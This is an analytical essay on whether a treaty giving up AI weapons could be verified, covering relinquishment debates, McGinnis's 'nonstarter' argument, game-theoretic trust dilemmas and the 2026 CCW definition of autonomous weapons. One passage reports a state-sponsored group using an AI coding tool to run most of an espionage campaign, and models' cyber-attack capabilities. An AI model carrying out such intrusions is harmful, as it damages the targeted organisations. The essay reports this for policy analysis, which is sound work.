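# A global treaty to give up AI weapons, and whether it could be verified

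## What it would mean to give up AI weapons by treaty

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Past agreements have covered poison gas, land mines, nuclear missiles and blinding lasers. For more than a decade, governments have discussed limiting autonomous weapons as well, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. These partly overlap with AI weapons, a wider class whose military effect depends on artificial intelligence (AI) software. Some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, as the Turkish news site Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

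A treaty to give up AI weapons needs states that want one and a way for each of them to check whether the others are complying. Arms controllers call this checking verification, and it is far from clear that it can work for weapons whose decisive part is software.

### Giving up a technology, or part of one

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology because it is too dangerous. The best-known case for it is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* article by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He reasoned that, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered organism or a sufficiently capable robot could copy itself. He also argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and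 closely guarded information, whereas knowledge alone might be enough for the newer technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

Joy considered alternatives before settling on relinquishment. He thought leaving Earth would abandon most of humanity to the danger, and defensive shields against self-replicating machines would be at least as hazardous as the machines. The only realistic course he saw was to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, even if that meant leaving some kinds of knowledge unpursued. His precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could easily copy them afterwards, so the country was safer not developing them. States later made the same renunciation by treaty in the Biological Weapons Convention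 of 1972, and renounced chemical weapons in 1993.

Joy thought verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and as hard as telling the forbidden activity from the legitimate one. This was manageable for nuclear weapons in 1945, because military and civilian work were reasonably separable and monitors could detect atomic tests and measure radioactivity. Joy conceded that the military and civilian uses of his three technologies could not be separated this way, and that private companies would do most of the work. Enforcement would therefore take something like the regime for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. He added that companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and that scientists would need a code of conduct and the courage to report violations.

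This is closer to a list of requirements than a plan. The comparison with biological weapons is weaker than Joy suggested, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and that some relinquishment was right, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nobody could give up a field such as nanotechnology because there is no single programme to shut down. It grows out of a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, and countless projects pursue it for different ends. He also argued that abandoning broad fields would sacrifice medical treatments and ruin any economy that tried it. Worst of all, in his view, the work would continue underground, among the people least likely to be careful.

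Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up selected dangerous applications without abandoning the whole field. His main example came from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, which proposed that nanotechnologists forgo devices able to replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another possible rule would forbid replicating devices from carrying their own copying instructions. A device would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server each time, which would help prevent unwanted copying.

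A treaty on AI weapons would be a fine-grained relinquishment in Kurzweil's sense, because it would give up only certain military applications and leave civilian AI alone. Neither he nor Joy was writing about such a treaty, since Joy feared machines that might replace humanity and Kurzweil's examples come from molecular technology. Arms control specialists have reached a similarly narrow approach. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, judged a ban on every military application of AI to be probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but saw some room for prohibiting or regulating specific uses.

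The narrower version has a drawback that Kurzweil did not discuss, and it follows from Joy's own rule of thumb. If a treaty outlawed nanotechnology altogether, finding any nanotechnology laboratory would prove a breach. If it outlawed only replicators that carry their own instructions, inspectors would also have to find out what the laboratory's devices contained. Narrowing a prohibition makes it easier for states to accept but often harder to check, and this tradeoff accounts for much of the difficulty with AI weapons.

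Some critics thought the idea hopeless. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, even though it is terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He doubted that anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on Joy's three technologies, and thought coercive enforcement would only turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. This is a strong objection to Joy's proposal, which required almost total abstention because a single self-replicating accident could be fatal. It is a weaker objection to a weapons treaty. As CNAS observed, hardly any arms control agreement has had a perfect record, and a partly successful one can still reduce civilian deaths or make a crisis less likely to escalate. A treaty on AI weapons could tolerate some cheating, though how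 much depends on what the cheater would gain.

### Four kinds of agreement

"Giving up" a weapon can mean several things in law. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* sorts agreements by the stage of a weapon's life they cover.

A non-proliferation agreement applies at the earliest stage and is meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for the means of making nuclear weapons. A ban leaves the technology open to everyone but forbids the weapon. For example, states that have joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel land mines may not develop, produce or stockpile them. A cap lets states have the weapon but limits how many. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set such limits on long-range nuclear arms.

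A rule on use governs how armed forces use their weapons in war but lets them keep those weapons. For instance, in the early twentieth century the law of the sea required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at the start of the First World War, but surfacing exposed a submarine to the guns of even a lightly armed merchant ship, and the restraint did not last.

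Non-proliferation looks like the least promising of these approaches for AI weapons. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and doubt that any regime could contain it, because it is dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses) and civilian engineers do most of the development. Many campaigners want a ban. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, calls for one on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. A cap could in principle apply to large armed drones, which outsiders have some chance of counting, though it would limit their number and not their autonomy. A rule on use might require human control, meaning that a person decides on, or can effectively limit, each use of force.

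The choice matters for verification because each kind of agreement calls for different evidence. A single land mine in a depot can show that a party to the mine ban has broken it, unless the treaty exempts that mine. If a treaty caps the number of missiles, an inspector who finds one learns very little until someone counts the rest. A state can break a rule on use with a weapon it is allowed to have, so the evidence has to come from the fighting.

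With AI weapons, a ban on the weapon tends to be hard to separate from a rule on how it is used. A treaty might allow a drone that waits for an operator to approve each strike and forbid a physically identical one that does not, and a photograph would not show which was which.

### How states check on one another

Verification means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping a treaty and judging whether it complies. Joy's biological weapons precedent needed no verification, because the United States gave up its weapons regardless of what others did. Under a treaty, each side usually holds back only if the others do too. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that fear of retaliation in kind does more than an agreement's legal form to make states comply. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always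 led to violations by the other. But a state cannot retaliate for a violation it has not noticed, and a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may cheat first to be safe.

In its full form, the process starts with each government declaring how many weapons of each type it has, where it keeps them, and which factories make them. A government can lie, but the declaration is still useful because it gives everyone else a specific claim to test, and finding one hidden depot is enough to show that it lied. Some treaties require little more than this. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections, though members must be open about getting rid of their stockpiles.

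Next, the other parties watch from outside the state's territory, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. These are called national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on them to check SALT I and SALT II, their agreements on long-range nuclear arms, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. The method suits large outdoor objects, such as missile silos. It also favours rich states, since a country without satellites has to rely on an ally to tell it what the pictures show.

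Satellites can't detect everything, so a treaty may also provide for on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a declared or suspected facility. Under a two-party agreement like New START, the inspectors were officials of the other side. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and under the Chemical Weapons Convention for a dedicated organisation in The Hague. They compare what they find with what the government declared. The chemical convention also allows one member to demand an inspection of a site that another member has never declared. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to admit visitors to their facilities on the moon, though nobody has yet used this right.

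Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and this is seldom the inspectors' job. In a treaty between two states, each government judges the other, and they may argue the matter in a joint commission. In the nuclear case, the inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's board, which is made up of governments and can report a state to the UN Security Council. The judgement is therefore political as well as technical. Governments may disagree about what an ambiguous finding means, or may prefer not to accuse a friendly state. A finding of breach carries no automatic penalty, so the other parties then choose how to respond.

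A hypothetical case shows where AI strains the sequence. Suppose a treaty required a human operator to approve every strike by an armed drone. A government declares 400 drones at six bases. Foreign satellites photograph the runways, and the count looks about right. Inspectors open one of the drones and find a camera, a processor and a radio link to the operator. All of this is as consistent with compliance as it is with a drone whose software can attack with the radio switched off, or will be able to after next month's update. The people judging compliance have plenty of evidence, but hardly any of it helps them determine whether the drones can attack without an operator's approval.

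Some scholars think such difficulties make the project futile. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), an essay by a law professor at Northwestern University, called verification of a global relinquishment treaty "a nonstarter", even for one limited to AI weapons, mainly because AI research needs few conspicuous facilities. As of November 2026 there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, and talks continue. On 21 November, a UN-backed conference in Geneva gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

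Lamberth and Scharre are less categorical than McGinnis. They expect verification to be hard for any military capability that relies on software, but they think intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can observe, or controls on computing hardware might make some agreements workable. The two sides disagree partly about technology and partly because they have different treaties in mind. Verifying a ban on AI research would require quite different evidence from verifying a rule about drone strikes, so the question is which AI weapons treaty, if any, could be verified, and how.

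## The argument that verification is a nonstarter

McGinnis dismissed a treaty in about two pages of *Accelerating AI*. He wrote the essay mainly to persuade the United States government to fund research into "friendly" AI, which would not decide on its own to harm people, but he first had to explain why prohibition was no alternative. He considered Joy's relinquishment of the technologies that could lead to "strong" AI together with a ban on AI weapons. He used strong AI to mean machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving, which later writers mostly call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of his reasons concern strong AI, but his conclusion also covers weapons.

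### The steps

His argument runs as follows. He never states step 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

1. States are unlikely to give up AI, or the research that speeds up computing, on their own.
2. If the United States did so anyway, the whole world would lose, because rogue states would have more reason to develop AI and the country best placed to keep the peace would be weaker.
3. The only realistic alternative is a global agreement, either to relinquish AI or to regulate AI weapons.
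4. Such an agreement can work only if the parties can verify it.
5. Verifying a prohibition on nuclear weapons is already beyond international institutions.
6. AI is much harder to verify than nuclear weapons, for four reasons:
   - there are many technical routes to strong AI, and researchers will probably find more;
   - the work needs no large infrastructure and "can be done in a garage";
   - it is within reach of institutions no richer than colleges, and perhaps of poorer ones;
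   - nobody can easily predict which discoveries will move the field forward.
7. So verifying a global treaty to relinquish AI, or even one that covers only the development of AI weapons, is a nonstarter.

McGinnis also doubted that rogue states such as Iran and North Korea would join. This problem is separate from verification, since a state outside the treaty has made no promise for inspectors to check. He also thought battlefield robots might reduce harm, partly because an army with no soldiers at risk could more readily use non-lethal force. That argument is about whether a ban is desirable, not whether it could be verified.

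The steps in McGinnis's argument that come before a global agreement are mostly political judgements. The American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was Joy's model, counts against the prediction that states won't act alone, and McGinnis does not discuss it. That precedent may not apply to AI, because a state gives up one weapon more easily when it has others that do the same job. The claim that the whole world would lose from American restraint depends on a favourable view of American power that many governments do not share.

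The step from "not alone" to "global" also leaves out agreements among a few states, such as the Soviet-American treaties on long-range missiles. There is some reason to leave them out for strong AI, since Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) warned in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, that a single uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. By contrast, a country that builds armed drones outside a treaty endangers its enemies, but the treaty could still be useful to everyone else.

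Steps 5 and 6 are different because they make factual claims that evidence can test. These claims concern whether inspectors have failed with nuclear weapons, how much equipment and money military AI takes, how many ways there are to build it, and whether anyone can say in advance which research matters. McGinnis offered little evidence for them. He cited Iran and North Korea for the nuclear claim and nothing for the garage or the colleges. He also limited his verdict to "current technology and current geopolitics", so his claims could have been true in 2010 and false now.

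The nuclear claim needs care because verification can fail for political as well as technical reasons. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observed that monitoring technology had already solved many problems and that the most serious remaining ones were political. Unlike technical progress, which lasts, détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. If so, what McGinnis called a lack of capability in international institutions may partly have been a lack of will among the governments behind them.

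Not everyone accepts that an AI treaty would be much harder to verify than a nuclear one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that the two problems are plausibly alike in important ways. In both, a treaty has to restrain companies as well as governments, and inspectors have to protect secrets, outwit well-funded cheats and track dual-use items across a whole country. However, the report predicts that states will be less willing to pay for verification of AI, at least while AI security remains a low priority.

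### The scientists' oath and the ban at home

Joy had suggested something like a Hippocratic oath for scientists and engineers. McGinnis understood it as a promise to do no research that could lead to AI capable of displacing humanity, and called it Joy's principal idea for carrying out relinquishment. This is ungenerous, since Joy had also asked for verification, but McGinnis's objections to the oath are good. Many scientists would refuse to swear because they do not share Joy's forecasts. Governments would stop others from keeping their word, since advances in computing matter so much to national defence. Companies would tempt scientists with large rewards. Even a scientist determined to comply would have trouble, because it is hard to know which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

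McGinnis concluded "for all these reasons" that verification was a nonstarter, but most of these reasons have little to do with verification. An oath fails if people break it, and states send inspectors because people break promises. Scientists' temptation to cheat is a reason to inspect them, but it doesn't show whether the inspectors would succeed.

The unpredictability of research is a problem for verification. If a scientist can't tell whether her project will lead to strong AI, an inspector reading her notes can't either, and the drafters of a treaty will struggle to define the forbidden work. But the problem shrinks as the work gets closer to a weapon, because an engineer who fits target-recognition software to a missile knows what it is for.

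McGinnis also argued that a government would find it difficult to enforce a ban on AI research even against its own residents, because the research is relatively easy to do and the resulting inventions would make money in more areas than nuclear research can. A government has police and courts, so if it cannot find the researchers, a visiting team of foreign inspectors has little chance. By contrast, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an online essay, argues that private developers would find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improved, and that the military would probably take over a private project important enough to national security.

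A weapons treaty mainly binds governments and their armed forces, so inspectors would be looking for violations by a defence ministry rather than by a graduate student. A ministry can probably hide things better, but it also signs contracts, trains crews and tests what it buys, all of which can leave evidence.

### From research to weapons

All four reasons in step 6 concern research towards strong AI. McGinnis extended the conclusion to "AI-related weapons development" without any further argument.

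His own essay gives grounds for treating the two separately. He wrote later in it that the destructive power of computerised weapons does not necessarily involve creating the kind of strong AI that could displace humanity. As evidence that AI was already changing war, he cited the growth in the number of Predator drones the United States had in use, from ten in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007, and the billions of dollars that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was spending on military projects that depended on computing. A fleet of 180 Predators can't be run from a garage, because aircraft of that size need factories, runways and maintenance crews, and foreign satellites can see at least some of these.

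The four reasons do not apply equally well to weapons. A treaty could forbid drones from choosing their own targets, even if there are many ways to program them to do so. A college could write the software and a small workshop could assemble a few small drones, so the points about infrastructure and money still partly apply, especially to cheap weapons. They apply less to an army that wants thousands of reliable weapons and soldiers who know how to use them. Unpredictable discoveries matter least, because a treaty could cover what a weapon does without anyone forecasting the science behind it.

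McGinnis could have made a better argument for his conclusion. What a weapons treaty forbids may exist only in software, which people can easily copy, hide and change. This would be a serious difficulty for verification even if strong AI turned out to be impossible. So McGinnis may be right about weapons, but the case has to rest on facts about weapons and their software rather than on how strong AI might be developed.

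His conclusion is also limited to the development of AI weapons. He did not consider a cap on the number of weapons or a rule on their use, either of which could allow development to continue.

Later writers have tended to be more pessimistic about AGI than about particular weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the American think tank RAND, concludes as a whole that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful about arms control for particular military uses, but only if everyone is clear about which uses are banned.

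### From "hard" to "nonstarter"

Even if the evidence supported everything in steps 5 and 6, it would follow only that verifying an AI treaty is very difficult and that inspectors would probably miss some violations. To conclude that verification is a nonstarter, McGinnis also needs a standard for how good verification has to be, and he gives none. Hardly any treaty could meet a standard that required catching every violation. Arms controllers usually ask for something closer to noticing serious cheating in time for the parties to respond, and whether an AI treaty could meet that standard depends on how much a cheater would gain and how quickly.

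States already check some weapons more closely than others. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, describes a partial tendency for oversight to increase with a weapon's danger. For lower-risk weapons, states mostly rely on lighter measures, such as monitoring requirements, and do without the transparency they want for the most dangerous ones. The analysis suggests that AI regulation would be most feasible at this lower level of oversight.

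The stakes are much higher for strong AI than for AI weapons, as Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained in an outline for a paper on AI arms races. Their concern was an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors and technology advances enormously faster. A state that reached this point a few months early might end up many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. Other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after they discover it, but a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any later sanctions. A treaty against this would need nearly perfect verification, because a single missed violation could be decisive.

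They thought automated weapons such as drones were much less disruptive than strong AI. A leading military that falls slightly behind in drone warfare can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter or defend against a rival. If so, the parties to a treaty on AI weapons could tolerate some undetected cheating. They made this judgement in 2011 about the great powers, and a small country facing a better-armed neighbour has fewer other weapons to rely on. Even so, verification too weak for strong AI might be good enough for some weapons.

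### Early replies

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited McGinnis among those who think AGI could be developed unnoticed much more easily than nuclear weapons. They replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which other states might plausibly detect without elaborate surveillance. They also noted that states have successfully regulated many technologies internationally. They generally favoured regulating AGI research because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not claim to know which approach would work best.

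The reply that advanced AI requires large investment challenges the premise that it could be built in a garage, but Sotala and Yampolskiy gave no figures for that investment. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much specialised computing power advanced AI takes and whether outsiders can detect it. The reply also doesn't address the dual-use problem. A large budget shows only that someone is doing expensive AI work, which would be legal under any treaty that permits civilian AI. States can regulate a technology internationally without verifying compliance very well, so the number of other technologies they regulate is weak evidence that an AI weapons treaty could be verified.

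Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with McGinnis about relinquishment. They knew of no general, multi-use technology similar to AGI that humanity had permanently given up, and they did not consider such proposals viable. They also cited the sociologist James Hughes, who thought biological weapons were a bad precedent because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology. His objection is sound against Joy's broad proposal, but the same fact is encouraging for an AI weapons treaty, which would also have states renounce the weapons and keep the civilian research.

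Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a different view. His paper *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual. He and Armstrong later wrote that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so checking a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both throughout the participating countries. Shulman hoped that states with enough to fear, and enough to gain from safer development, might agree to it anyway.

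Shulman also suggested that AI could help with verification. Early systems could search surveillance data for signs of forbidden projects. Machine inspectors could have unlimited access to a state's secrets and report only treaty violations, which would remove one of the main reasons for refusing inspections. But the state under inspection would first have to be sure that the inspector's software did nothing else, which is much the same problem as checking the software in a weapon.

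The economist James Miller was more pessimistic in *Singularity rising* (2012). According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that secretly developing AGI in breach of a treaty would be so easy that most states might do it, even though all would be better off avoiding a race. He also thought that a state might start a nuclear war if it believed a rival was close to AGI, because it would rather lose most of its population in the retaliation than lose the race.

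Game theory helps show where Shulman and Miller disagree. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only because it fears the other will.

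Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone is worth 3, racing against a rival who also races is worth 2, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If *p* is the state's estimate of the probability that its rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The state does better to hold back if *p* is above two thirds, and good verification might give it that much confidence.

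Shulman's argument, in effect, lowers the value of racing. If the danger of an accident takes 1 off both racing outcomes, racing is worth 1 + *p*, and the state should hold back once *p* is above one third. Fear of the technology partly makes up for weak verification. But suppose there is no such danger and racing alone is worth 5, because the winner would dominate everyone else. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for any *p*. The state would cheat even if it fully trusted its rival, so verification would help only if it led to a penalty large enough to make racing worth less than holding back.

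Miller's prediction could come true in either kind of dilemma, since states might cheat because winning is worth so much or because they cannot see into one another's laboratories and assume the worst. If they cheat out of suspicion, the prediction depends on the disputed premise that secret development is easy, and evidence that rivals can detect large AI projects would weaken it. Detection alone is not enough to stop states that cheat to win. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, gives some reason to worry about this second motive: some nuclear agreements rest partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, and a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

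Shulman, Miller, and Katzke and Futerman all had AGI or something beyond it in mind, and the numbers would be different for an AI weapons treaty. A secret stock of autonomous drones is unlikely to give its owner permanent dominance, so there is less to gain by cheating. But drones don't threaten to wipe out humanity, so the shared fear Shulman describes would do less to deter states from cheating. The outcome would then depend more on *p*, and therefore on how much each government can find out about the other's weapons.

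## What counts as an AI weapon

The weapons a treaty covers determine how much a government needs to find out about its rivals. McGinnis wrote about AI weapons, diplomats at the UN discuss autonomous weapons, and some critics of arms control are thinking of every military use of AI. These classes overlap less than one would expect from their names, and evidence that would prove a breach of a treaty on one may be useless for a treaty on another.

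### Three definitions

The UN talks use a functional definition, which classifies a weapon by what it can do without a person, regardless of the technology inside. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 its group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on a non-binding text that describes lethal autonomous weapons. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, analysed the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The text describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" (attacking) a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

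Under the CCW text, whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends largely on what it is "capable" of doing. Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair said that neither the designers' purpose nor the system's primary function matters, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. For example, the US Marine Corps has chosen a gun for an air defence system. The gun's maker markets it as a defence against drones, but TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reported that it can target people too. If it can also fire at people without an operator, it is an autonomous weapon under the CCW text.

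This means inspectors do not have to prove what a designer intended. But a capability can go unused in a weapon's software for years, so watching the weapon in service may not reveal it.

The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category of targets. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks only that, the weapon appears to fall outside the definition because people have chosen the targets. If they tell the weapon to look for tanks and it works out which ones to attack, the definition covers it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that even these weapons are generally assumed not to define their own targets. They compare what their sensors detect with a profile that their operators set in advance.

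The condition about loss of life seems to be a late addition. Sari quotes a draft sentence from June 2026 that covers much the same systems but does not mention death. Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted the text in the final hours, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The condition may not exclude much, though. The chair said the test of capability extends to the manner of attack, so a weapon that can kill may count even if it has never killed anyone.

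The United States also defines autonomous weapons by function. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication.

AI weapons are those whose military effect depends on AI software, even if a person decides on every shot. McGinnis meant the class to be this broad. He gives the growing Predator fleet as an example, although crews flew Predators by remote control and decided when to fire.

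The words "AI" and "depends" in this definition are both imprecise. "AI" has no settled meaning. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, which Dodge and Hochberg (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, defined it as machines' ability to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. That could include a good deal of old-fashioned automation. A rough test of whether a weapon depends on AI is whether it could still do its job without it. Often it could, but more slowly or less accurately, and a treaty would need to say how much worse it must perform to count as dependent.

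The broadest class includes any military system that uses AI, such as weapons and software that translates intercepted messages, schedules repairs or sorts satellite photographs. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, so even a ban on all military AI would not cover some of the weapons discussed in the UN talks.

### Five hard cases

The differences show up most clearly in borderline cases. The table applies the three definitions to five of them.

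| Case | Autonomous weapon? | AI weapon? | Military system that uses AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ship-defence gun, such as Phalanx | Yes | Doubtful, unless its control software counts as AI | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Remotely piloted drone that locks on to its target when the enemy jams its radio link | No if it can only follow a target that the operator chose; yes if it can choose one itself | Yes, if AI does the tracking | Yes, if AI does the tracking |
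| Software that proposes targets to a human | No, as long as a person has to decide on each attack | Disputed, because the weapon works without it | Yes |
| General-purpose language model that can carry out cyber attacks | Probably not | Arguably, while someone is using it to attack | Only if armed forces use it |
| Civilian image-recognition model on a hobby drone | Yes, once the drone carries a weapon and can choose a target | Yes, once the drone carries a weapon | Only if armed forces use it |

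Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for threats, evaluates them, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, without an operator's input during the engagement. It can kill people because it can fire at crewed aircraft. A treaty that banned every weapon meeting the functional definition would therefore ban a gun that navies have relied on for decades. Sari notes that such systems have so far mostly faced military targets in places with few civilians, which is a reason to regulate autonomous weapons by target and location rather than ban them all.

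The jammed drone is harder to classify because the answer depends on what it does in the last seconds of its flight. Weapons have long automated parts of an attack. A CNAS report (2021) lists tracking targets, suggesting them to operators, timing the shot and homing in on the target among the functions that the US military automated. A drone that can only home in on the lorry its operator marked therefore does little that is new, but one that looks for its own target after losing contact is an autonomous weapon.

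A strike in Ukraine shows how difficult it is to tell whether a person or software selected a target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which relays an investigation by *The New York Times*, says that people directed the drone to the petrol station and that software then chose the specific target, apparently some propane tanks. If an operator had marked the tanks beforehand, a person would have selected the target, but the explosion would have looked the same.

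Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous. A scale describes the jammed drone better than a yes or no does, but it would not make verification easier. A treaty would still have to set a cutoff on that scale, and inspectors would need to know more about a weapon to place it on the scale than to answer yes or no.

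Software that proposes targets falls outside the functional definition because it does not itself apply force. Sari calls such programs decision-support systems because they inform people who decide whether to attack. But he thinks the September wording has made the boundary less clear. Earlier drafts required the components of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one, but EJIL: Talk! leaves open whether it does. If Sari is right, inspectors might examine every part of a network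 without finding an autonomous weapon, because the weapon exists only when the parts work together.

A general-purpose language model fits all three definitions badly. The same program can help an office worker write software or an attacker break into someone else's. Dodge and Hochberg cite two disclosures by the AI company Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, although only about four of the intrusions succeeded. In April 2026 it reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. Governments also test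 for such skills. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a network.

Even so, none of this clearly makes a model an autonomous weapon, because the CCW text requires a weapon and a death. A cyber attack can kill, for example by cutting off a hospital's electricity, but the diplomats in Geneva probably did not mean to include a program that mostly answers questions and writes code. The model might count as an AI weapon during an attack and as an office tool an hour later. If a company runs it for civilian customers, it is not even a military system. Horowitz and Kahn treat autonomous weapons and the safety of the most advanced AI models as different problems. They certainly are for verification, because inspectors could examine every drone in a country and learn nothing about the models in its data centres.

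Neither the hobby drone nor the image-recognition model is a weapon when someone buys or downloads it. The combination becomes one when somebody adds explosives and connects the software to the steering, which could happen in an afternoon. The Zaporizhzhia drone also contained a part that anyone can buy. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer used in robotics projects, in the wreckage. The CCW wording handles the hobby drone fairly well because it covers the combination but not the separate parts. But under that wording, inspectors have nothing to find until someone has put the parts together.

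### What a treaty could forbid, and what outsiders could see

A treaty's drafters must also decide how early in a weapon's life the rules begin. National rules can cover every stage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2023) reprinted with comments, applies to their design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use. The Pentagon can enforce this because it can read its own files and question its own staff. Foreigners see much less, and what they see depends on the stage.

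Outsiders have the least evidence to work with if a treaty forbids research. They can read published papers, see which laboratories a defence ministry funds and notice when scientists in a promising field stop publishing. But Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* notes that companies and universities do most of the relevant work, mainly for civilian projects such as self-driving cars. A method for recognising vehicles in aerial photographs could help a traffic department or guide a missile. Some states would also resist a ban on research. At the September session, Türkiye said for the record that the text should not affect legitimate research or require anyone to share source code.

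Development is easier to interpret because someone has set out to build a particular weapon. In an open country this leaves public records such as budgets, contracts and advertisements, which is how reporters learned of the Marines' gun. A secretive government publishes far less. A ban that relied on such records would expose violations in open countries but miss them in closed ones, which gives open countries a good reason not to sign. Even full records may mislead, since a ministry can order a "navigation aid" that also chooses targets.

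Outsiders can observe some weapons tests. Satellites can photograph a test range, and foreign receivers may pick up the signals between a drone and its operator. If the signals stop and the drone then hits a moving target, software was probably steering it, though a person may have chosen the target beforehand. But engineers can also test target-selection software indoors on recorded video, which outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

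Forbidding tests might be unwise in any case. The July 2026 draft of the CCW text would have required them, including in realistic and varied conditions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, urged states to keep this requirement because it considers testing essential to meaningful human control. Under a treaty with this requirement, a foreign government that photographs a test cannot tell whether the state is preparing to break the rules or to obey them.

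Production leaves evidence in factories, shipments and orders for parts. This evidence is useful for monitoring ships and large aircraft, but of little use for small drones, whose cameras, motors and processors are ordinary goods, or for software, which needs no factory.

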